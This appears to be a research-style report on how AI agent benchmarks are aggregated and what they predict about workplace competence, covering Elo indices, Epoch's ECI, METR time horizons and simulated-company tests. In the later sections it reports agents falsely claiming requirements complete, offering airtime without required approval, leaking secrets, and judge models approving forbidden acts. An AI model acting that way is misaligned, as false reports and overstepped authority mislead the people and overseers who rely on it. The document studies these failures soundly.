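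AA-Briefcase is the part of the index that most resembles work in an organisation, but it still simplifies that work. Its projects run over several simulated weeks and include thousands of files, such as exported chat messages, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. However, the agent completes each task in a separate run and cannot use its own earlier work. For later weeks, it may get reference files that are the same for every model. This makes comparisons fairer, because a mistake in week one does not affect week two. It also means that the scores do not reflect how an agent's early mistakes might spoil its later work in a company.

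### Averages and rankings

Every average of different tests implies an exchange rate between them. AA-Briefcase produces a rating rather than a percentage, using the Elo system, in which a model gains points by beating others in pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula

component score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. A gain of 200 Elo points therefore adds 10 percentage points to this component and, at its weight of 15%, 1.5 points to the index. Solving another 10% of the Terminal-Bench tasks adds one point. The designers chose this exchange rate, and a company might value the two improvements quite differently.

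Tests on which scores are far apart also have more influence on an average. With equal weights, model Y leads model X by 72.5 to 70. Suppose half of the office tasks stop working and both models' office scores halve. X now leads by 57.5 to 53.75, even though Y is still better at office work and neither model has changed.

Combining rankings avoids having to decide how many points on one test equal a point on another, because it uses only the order of models on each test. But it treats a one-point lead the same as a forty-point lead, and it can make the order of two models depend on a third. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests, which gives A an average rank of 1.4 and B an average rank of 1.6. Then a new model, C, comes last on those three tests and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B moves ahead of A even though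 neither model's scores have changed.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied this problem in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They treat tests as voters and models as candidates, and apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections. The theorem implies that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once, including that a third candidate should not affect the order of two others. Zhang and Hardt then examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more diverse benchmarks, whose tests disagreed more about the order of models, were less stable, meaning that their overall rankings shifted more under changes that should not matter.

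The evidence for a trade-off between varied tasks and stable rankings comes from benchmarks that predate today's agent suites, but the trade-off complicates claims about organisations. A suite that represented a whole company would need very different kinds of work, from sales to accounting. If models had different strengths in these areas, small changes in how the tasks are weighted could change which model ranks first. A suite with a very stable ranking might be stable because its tests all favour the same models.

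### A shared harness

Harbor, the software that Shi and colleagues used for their experiments, removes some avoidable differences between benchmarks. It puts each task's instructions, working environment, tests and reference solution into a common format, so that any connected agent can attempt it. The researchers converted more than 80 benchmarks this way and ran the same agents on the original and converted versions to check that the results matched.

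In the main experiment, each model ran in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its own company's harness, such as Codex or Claude Code. After the researchers accounted for differences between benchmarks, the estimated effects spanned 45 percentage points across models and about 9 across harnesses, so the choice of model mattered about five times as much.

That ratio partly reflects which models were tested. They ranged from GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, so they differed far more than the leading models do from one another. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, only six points separated first place from GPT-5.6 Sol in sixth. A harness effect of 9 points could easily change the order of models with such close scores. The experiment also tested each company's harness only with that company's models, which makes it harder to separate the harness's effect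 from the model's.

A shared harness may not be neutral either. Codex and Claude Code let an agent repeatedly check and revise its work, while Terminus-2 moves it through planning, execution and completion in a fixed order. An agent that depends on revision is at a greater disadvantage in Terminus-2. Using one harness helps compare models, but a company that plans to buy Codex or Claude Code should compare the complete products.

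In this common format, scores still depended heavily on the benchmark, but rankings were more consistent. Shi and colleagues selected 12 benchmarks, and the model ranking on each of the others had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the ranking on at least one of the 12. Rankings based on three tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full rankings. Rankings agree more easily when the models differ widely in ability. Results on some specialised tests, including FinanceAgent, which covers financial analysis, were hard to predict from the others, so an employer that needs specialised work should be cautious about relying on a general ranking.

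### Comparisons that remain valid

Scores are directly comparable when models are run on the same version of a suite with the same harness rules, budget and graders. Even then, a small lead may be due to chance. On 1 September, Fable 5.1 scored 1,853 Elo points on GDPval-AA and Claude Opus 5 scored 1,824, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

Scores can be compared across versions for models that were run on both. From version 4.1.1 to 4.3, Fable 5.1 went from 66 to 53, Opus 5 from 63 to 51, Fable 5 from 62 to 50, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 61 to 47. Their order did not change, which is some evidence that it does not depend on one choice of tests. However, the drops range from 12 to 14 points, so subtracting a fixed number would not reliably convert old scores into new ones, and a model with only an old score would need to be run again.

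Raschka (2026) follows this rule in a gallery of 110 language models, storing scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields. At the gallery's early November update, only 15 of the models had a total for version 5.0. Keeping the versions separate prevents false comparisons but leaves many older models without a current score.

Separate scores for each kind of work are usually more useful to an employer than a total, provided the employer checks what they include. Although Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 overall, Fable led by 60 to 57 on a "Strategy & Ops" index that Artificial Analysis calculates from some of the same tests. On one of those tests, AutomationBench-AA, Astra completed 41.6% of the workflows in full and Fable completed 32.1%. A company that wants an agent to run its sales and support workflows would have more reason to choose Astra, but would still have to plan for unfinished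 workflows, since neither model completed even half of them.

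## Single scales built from many benchmarks

Researchers often cannot compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model on the same tests, because the older tests are now too easy and the older model would have failed almost all of the newer ones. Two organisations have tried to solve this problem by putting models on a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from dozens of benchmarks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's success on its own mix of tasks as a length of human working time, called a time horizon.

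### How overlapping models join benchmarks

The ECI treats a score as the result of a gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The result is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Far above or below that point the curve is nearly flat, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes between models there.

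The slope determines how quickly a benchmark's scores rise as ECI increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so the calculation infers both from the scores, using models tested on more than one benchmark to link the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. An old model was tested only on the easier one and scored 50%. A new model was tested only on the harder one and scored 73%. A third model scored 88% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one, which puts it 20 points above the easier benchmark on the common scale and level with the harder one. The benchmarks are therefore 20 points apart.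 Since the old model is level with the easier benchmark and the new model is 10 points above the harder one, the new model is 30 points ahead of the old one, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

This comparison assumes that the third model's scores on both benchmarks reflect its ability. If it had seen some of the easier benchmark's answers and would otherwise have scored 73% there, the benchmarks differ in difficulty by only 10 points, and the new model's lead is 20 points.

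In practice there are many links, so one bad score has less effect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the original version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores are most informative.

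The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* describes absolute values as meaningless by themselves. Even the claim that all ten-point gaps are equal depends on the choice of an S-shaped formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection to IQ scores, since going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

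### What the overall number loses

GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable's 167. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record. A software company that relied on the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

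To produce these subject scores, Epoch AI keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one subject. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a software score of 167 does as well on software benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 167 should. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have done better on software than their general scores predict in most generations, so Fable's result fits a pattern across releases.

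The overall lead was also small. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points represent roughly seven weeks of progress. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the two models' capability, a two-point lead would raise the score by 4 percentage points with WeirdML's slope and by 10 with ARC-AGI's. The published 90% intervals for two earlier models, o1 and o3, are each about three points wide. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than before. Epoch AI recalculates all the values together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't.

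Epoch AI rescales each subject score to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the subject scores cannot show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to create a separate score for that field. A general score of 166 was therefore based on hardly any evidence about security work. The same applies to negotiating, managing and most other work that the benchmarks leave out. Ho and colleagues write that their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

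### Task length as a scale

METR's scale uses a familiar unit, time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks mostly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

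The next step is to fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. The equation that METR (2026) gives for the chance of success simplifies to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only 71 minutes. Taken literally, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, but an employer who needs dependable work should care more about these shorter horizons than about the headline figure.

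The suite's tasks belong to about 80 families, each with one to 20 similar tasks. To stop the large families from dominating, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much. Dropping this rule changes the estimated horizons by less than 10%.

The shape of the curve can matter more. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

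Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a method that let difficulty rise at different rates along the scale. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

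### Revision and saturation

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The horizons of existing models also changed.

| Model | Horizon with 170 tasks | Horizon with 228 tasks |
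|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Progress looked faster because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, equivalent to annual growth rising from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which changed the estimated trend.

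Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons much more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis under several assumptions about those times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the ratios between models would not change. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the estimated growth.

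The larger suite soon became inadequate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, calls it "nearly saturated". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR had no data at the upper end of that interval. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

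More tasks would help only if they were long enough. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April, points out that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so more than a third of the suite contributed almost nothing to locating the model's horizon. A METR employee agreed that the horizon was too long for the suite to measure accurately, but added that differences between models were more certain than the wide intervals suggest, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model. Building longer tasks is slow, and the existing human measurements had already taken several researcher-years.

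In November, METR released a new version of its time-horizon tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon for coding and this kind of work would hide the difference in how well models do each, which matters to employers.

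### What a one-year horizon would mean

If the trend continues, METR will eventually measure horizons of a year or more. A one-year horizon would mean that an agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes one expert a year. It would not measure how long the agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people. It also would not show that the agent could do a company's work for a year, since a firm with 100 employees does 100 person-years of work in that time.

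Little of an organisation's work consists of year-long tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a company's invoices or customer calls would count the same way. For these, the success rate on short tasks matters more than the time horizon. Other work is long and connected, but usually because many people contribute to it.

METR's tasks lack most of those connections. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge. Agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests.

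Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original time-horizon paper, has warned against speculating about horizons of months or years, because most projects of that length require collaboration. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the project with no feedback at all, which would come closer to replacing the people around that person as well. The tasks behind the published horizons involved no repeated exchanges with a person, so the results can't be used to choose between these readings.

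The horizon would also apply only to the kind of work in the suite. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizon for negotiating contracts were one-hundredth as long as its horizon for software, an agent with a one-year software horizon (about 2,000 working hours) would have a negotiation horizon of 20 hours.

A 50% chance of success may not mean that a second attempt would help. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying could help.

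### The general factor

The best argument for single scales is that benchmarks rank models more similarly than their different subjects would suggest. Epoch AI compared model rankings on benchmarks that had enough models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

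A principal component analysis gives a similar result. This method finds weighted combinations of benchmark scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component accounted for about half of the variation, and doing better on any benchmark raised a model's score on that component. The second component accounted for barely more variation than random data would produce. It separated models that were good at acting through tools from those that were better at vision and mathematics. Claude models were at one end, which explains the name "Claudiness".

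If a few dimensions explain most differences between models, a handful of results can predict many others. Ho and colleagues used the ECI's capability estimates to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon and got an R² of 0.85 (1 is perfect prediction). The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The two scales have different units and mostly different tasks, so their agreement is good evidence that each measures something beyond its own questions.

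As with the Harbor rankings, part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ability. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of 2026, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises correlations. An employer would be choosing among the leading models, whose order can easily reverse from one subject to another, as it did with Astra and Fable. The component analysis also filled in missing scores using the scores of similar models, which can make the data look more uniform than they are.

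The number of factors also depends on the tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. Its explanation is that such studies need tests covering all the relevant abilities, and nobody has established what those are for AI.

Even a strong general factor could have two different causes. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, a single underlying ability improves, and performance rises on everything that depends on it. In the "contingent" case, developers train many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Both would produce the high correlations in today's data. But if the cause is deep, models with better general scores should also improve at work that developers have not trained for, such as keeping a department's plans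 consistent after a reorganisation. If the cause is contingent, someone may have to train models for that work separately.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the same analysis, TheAgentCompany, which simulates work among colleagues at a software firm, had the largest weight on the second component but was not among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights on the first. A general score may therefore be less informative about this kind of work, although the second component is too weak to establish that.

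### Ranking and absolute level

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on how scores differ between models, not on how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on coding, and 20%, 30% and 40% on running an office. The correlation is perfect, and it would still be perfect if the office scores were 2%, 3% and 4%. In both cases the coding scores identify the best model for the office, but not whether that model does 40% of the work or 4%.

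The ECI has this property because its scale comes entirely from comparisons between models. Epoch AI notes that it reflects how hard tasks are for AIs on average, not for people. A weakness that all models share therefore appears as difficulty in the benchmark. For example, two models with capabilities of 150 and 160 should score 50% and 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. If the benchmark also required agents to ask colleagues for missing information, which neither model does reliably, their scores might drop to 12% and 27%. The formula would still fit if the benchmark's difficulty were raised to 170. Both models would keep their capability scores, although they would complete far less of the work.

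A benchmark on which every model scores zero does not help to rank them, and a weakness in a skill that no benchmark tests does not show up in the data, even if the existing benchmarks are highly correlated. A model can therefore lead the ranking and still do inadequate work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the ECI both fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

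Claims about a model's absolute level need a reference point outside the group of models. METR's human times provide one, an important advantage over the ECI, but the resulting levels can be wrong by a factor of two or more and apply to a particular kind of task. The ECI can also predict absolute scores on benchmarks of known difficulty. For instance, a model with 150 points should score about 72% on ARC-AGI. To make such a prediction for a finance department's work, someone would first have to estimate the work's difficulty by running several models on it, and those runs would already show how much of the work the models can do.

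## Experiments with one agent in a simulated company

Several research groups now test member competence directly by giving one agent a job in a simulated company and grading its work. An early example, TheAgentCompany (December 2024), simulated a software firm with its own websites, code repositories, chat tools and colleagues. The agents of the time completed a range of everyday tasks but far from all of them, even though the tasks were well-defined administrative and coding work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the colleagues in such tests have mostly served as sources of information. Newer tests also include promises that the agent has no right to make and colleagues with conflicting interests.

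### Requirements held by colleagues

A request to a software team often leaves out much of what the programmer needs to know. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation with 101 development assignments, each in a different open-source program. The agent works in a simulated engineering firm with 26 colleagues who know different things. It starts with a short handover text and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and company records, some of which conflict. Hidden tests then check its code.

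In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the reference solution for an assignment adds, on average, almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, and that about six colleagues hold requirements for each assignment. The agent has eight hours and completes an assignment only if its code passes every test.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests of new behaviour and completed eight assignments (7.9%). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed seven. None of the other nine models passed more than 39.1% of the tests or completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages.

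To find out how much of this came from missing information, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for Astra, but neither model completed more assignments. Collecting requirements was therefore an obstacle, but much of the remaining difficulty was the technical challenge of a long programming job.

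The completion rate is too coarse to support many further conclusions. An agent can meet many more requirements without completing any more assignments, and with eight successes in 101, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. There is also no human result for comparison, so it is hard to know how many assignments a good programmer would finish in this firm, or how many of the tests reject correct work, as some in SWE-bench Verified did.

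The records of what Opus 5.5 did are more informative. It sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for the matter but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Colleagues asked it to wait in 450 cases, and in 153 of them it never followed up. In 49 runs, it stopped while part of the assignment was still open. Of the 826 requirements it reported as complete, 255 failed their tests. An ordinary coding suite would record the faulty code but not the missing follow-ups or the false reports. In a company, a false report may do more damage than the faulty code, because the next person relies on it.

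### Finding the right file or person

The SWE-CoWork comparison varied what the agent knew but kept the assignment fixed. Two other studies did the same on a smaller scale, with tasks that agents can usually finish.

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured the effect of having an expert pick the files for a task, as benchmark developers usually arrange. They used a real company's donated records to simulate a pharmaceutical firm with six employee positions. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks based on real events at that company. Each expert also chose a set of materials for every task. The sets had a median of nine items, whereas an employee in the firm could see hundreds of files, 775 in some positions.

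Three agents attempted the tasks under both conditions. They met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given an expert's selection of material and 68.0% when given everything the employee could see. The difference came from how often they found the necessary evidence, which they read for 90.4% of the criteria in the first condition and 72.8% in the second. When they had read the evidence, they met similar shares of the criteria, 82.7% and 84.2%.

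Because there were only eight tasks, the 95% interval for the loss is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points, and on one task the agents did 13 points better with all the files. The agents ranked in the same order with and without the experts' selections, but Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 grew from 7.7 points with them to 14.2 points without them. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed a task's result by 6.6 points on average. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on the judgement of whoever chose the files.

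Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, changed the people around the agent instead. They ran 18 retail tasks from τ-bench in three settings. In the first, the agent has all the shop's tools and talks only to the customer. In the second, one colleague has all the tools, and the agent knows this. In the third, six colleagues each have some of the tools and knowledge, and the agent has to find out who can do what. The correct final state of the shop's database is the same in every setting.

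All four models in the study did worse with six colleagues than with one, and for two of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest success rate with six colleagues, 65%. Its rate was 11 points lower than with one colleague, but that difference could be due to chance. From the weakest to the strongest model, the number of failures in which the agent lacked necessary information fell from 37 to 10, while the number of failures to carry out the work correctly hardly changed.

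The third setting differs from the second in several ways at once: there are more people to write to, nobody announces what they can do, and colleagues who cannot help never refer the agent to someone who can. Hsu and Lu acknowledge that people in real organisations make such referrals, so the loss in an ordinary office might be smaller. They also could not tell whether information was missing because the agent asked a poor question or because a simulated colleague gave a wrong answer.

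Even so, changing the surroundings of a fixed task gives better evidence about organisational difficulty than comparing two entirely different benchmarks. In these small studies, hiding files or dividing authority lowered scores moderately, and better models were less likely to fail for lack of information. General improvements in task performance may therefore carry over to this part of office work.

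### A workday in CoworkerBench

An employee also has to know when not to act. In one CoworkerBench task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, so the agent has to rebuild the schedule and inform the newsroom and other departments. It also has to deal with an advertiser whose show has lost its slot. It must not offer the advertiser a replacement until the sales manager has agreed in writing, and it can learn this from a contract in its files.

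GPT-6.2 Astra did this job three times. It passed all 12 of the task's checks once, and the other two times it offered airtime without approval. In one of those two cases it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received the email. The schedule was otherwise in order.

The benchmark has 100 such days in 60 occupations, with 482 simulated coworkers and 566 checks. The agent starts with a position, an email address and a folder of the material a new employee would get, but no assigned task. It finds its work in the inbox or receives it during the day. A run passes only if it passes every check. Some checks (28.6%) forbid an action, and the rest require one.

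Simulated coworkers could easily make such a test unrepeatable, so the software around them limits what they can do:

- Time in the company advances only when the agent acts. Each of the agent's turns costs 30 simulated seconds, however long the model takes to compute it.
- A coworker acts only when something the agent does reaches it or when the day's script calls on it. Coworkers cannot start conversations among themselves that change the task.
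- The software discards any run in which a scripted event did not happen as written, for example because a coworker left out a fixed line.
- Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a correct workday passed every check and that about seven deliberately wrong ones failed the checks written for them.

One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays every coworker and grades every check. Two people reviewed 150 runs and agreed on a verdict for each, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 94.7% of them. In all eight exceptions, the model passed a run that the reviewers marked as a fail, so the published pass rates may be slightly too high.

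These controls address many of the objections to earlier benchmarks, including the lack of evidence that a grader catches wrong work, but they don't show whether the rules are the right ones. Human reviewers called the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews, and a separate team rated 501 of 562 checks fair. Barres works for Mercor, which could profit from demand for tests like this, but others can examine the benchmark's public code and tasks.

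### Technical work and restraint

CoworkerBench classifies its checks as technical or organisational, following the distinction in Barres and colleagues' audit of benchmarks. Across eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. The table lists organisational checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a secret, separately.

| What the check requires | Checks | Average of eleven models | Three strongest configurations |
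|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 238 | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational work other than discretion and fairness | 254 | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% | 74.1% |

(Weighting the last two rows by their number of checks gives about 73% for the average model, so the 69.7% must come from some other way of averaging. The gap is about 20 points with the first figure and 23 with the second.)

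The size of this gap depends partly on the design, because the researchers chose everyday situations that were technically easy but organisationally difficult. The result shows that an agent can handle nearly all the figures, records and schedules in a job and still overstep its authority, but not that organisational work is harder for AI than technical work in general. Among the strongest agents' failed runs on tasks with both kinds of check, 79% passed every technical check.

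The most common failure of discretion was to reveal a secret through the wording of a refusal. For example, if a colleague asks whether someone is about to be dismissed and the agent answers "I can't discuss that before Friday's announcement", the colleague now knows roughly what will happen on Friday.

Nine models ran at both a lower and a higher reasoning effort setting. At the higher setting, failures fell by 30% on checks that required an action and by 10% on checks that forbade one. The two improvements differed by 2.6 percentage points, which was just short of statistical significance in a task-by-task comparison. Higher effort may still be worth the money, since going from low to maximum effort raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate from 55.1% to 68.2% and its cost from $0.43 to $2.28 per workday.

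Agents do respect prohibitions in some settings. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-service and sales workflows. On tasks with prohibitions, the systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of trials, but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Many of these prohibitions concern a particular tool or record, so they can be specified exactly in code, whereas in CoworkerBench an agent can break a rule with one suggestive sentence in an email. A good record of following explicit restrictions may therefore be weak evidence that an agent will respect a limit it has to infer.

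Other models are also poor at noticing these mistakes. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 runs and judge, without seeing the checks, whether the agent had handled the day well. Four flagged only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. The judges had described the forbidden act and approved of it in 39% of the lapses they let pass on checks that every quality-control review had called fair. Claude Fable 5.2 approved of the airtime offer on the ground that "the slot is hers to schedule". A company that used one model to supervise another could miss the same errors, much as the small judge in Im's study passed every forbidden database change.

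### People in the same job

The pass rates would be easier to interpret if we knew how well a competent employee does on the same workdays. Among the simulated companies, CoworkerBench alone gives a partial answer, from 54 professionals who took the agent's place. Those who worked without an AI assistant met 39.6% of the checks and passed every check on only 6.2% of workdays. An assistant raised the share of checks they met by about 20 percentage points.

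The average agent did better overall than the participants, including both those with assistants and those without. It led by 26 percentage points on technical checks, by 21 on organisational checks other than discretion, and by one on discretion and fairness. The 95% interval for the last difference runs from −11 to 15, so either group could be better on discretion and fairness.

Barres and colleagues treat the human scores as a minimum, so the results do not mean that agents already make better colleagues than people. The participants were new to the company, and its clock ran eight times faster than real time. An agent can read a long handbook in one turn, which takes 30 simulated seconds. The participants explained 286 of the checks they missed, and said they would or probably would have met 204 of them in their own jobs.

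The study is more useful for comparing kinds of work than for comparing people with machines. Time pressure explains unfinished work much better than it explains revealing a secret, since keeping quiet takes no time. Participants' relatively strong results on discretion fit that explanation. An experienced employee who already knew the company's rules would be a fairer comparison for an employer, but the study does not include one.

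### The same day three times

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent, passed 68.2% of single runs. On the 94 tasks for which it had three graded runs, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success and the runs were independent, it would pass about 97% of them at least once and about 32% every time.

The agent's failures cluster by task. It passed 47 of the 94 tasks on all three runs, failed 15 on all three and had mixed results on the other 32. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have failed only about three of them on all three runs. This clustering helps an employer who can identify the agent's weak spots in advance, because a person can take over those tasks. But three passes are limited evidence that a task is safe to give the agent, because an agent with an 80% chance of success would pass three times in a row about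 half the time.

The mixed tasks are more troubling, because one successful trial would give a false impression of reliability. In half of them, the agent did something it was not supposed to do in at least one failed run. An employer may be able to correct a wrong figure before anyone uses it, but a customer who has received an offer will still know about it even if the employer withdraws it.

The ranking of agents can also depend on whether they must pass a task once or every time. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 81% of tasks at least once, compared with 69% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini passed 40% every time, compared with 36% for Fable. The second difference is too small to establish that Gemini is more consistent, but it shows that the agent that passes the most tasks at least once may not be the most reliable. Reliability also varies between kinds of work. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the leading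 system averaged 85.5% and passed 78.2% of tasks in all three rounds, a much smaller gap than Astra's.

### What general capability predicts

The researchers also tested whether conventional scores can predict performance in a workplace by comparing the CoworkerBench results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks that mostly leave out this kind of work. Across the nine models with both scores, the single-run success rate on CoworkerBench had a correlation of 0.93 with the index. The benchmarks that make up the index had correlations of 0.58 to 0.98 with it across the same models, so in this respect CoworkerBench is much like a conventional benchmark.

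This correlation is substantial evidence in favour of task-family scores. Someone who knew only a model's results on mathematics, coding and similar tests could have predicted fairly well where it would rank as a simulated coworker. As with other correlations of this kind, part of the agreement comes from including models of very different ability. The ranking was less certain at the top, where seven configurations showed no statistically significant difference in the share of tasks they passed on every run.

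The correlation does not show how well an agent will perform in absolute terms. The index could be used to identify GPT-6.2 Astra as a strong candidate, but not to predict that Astra would get only half of the days right every time.

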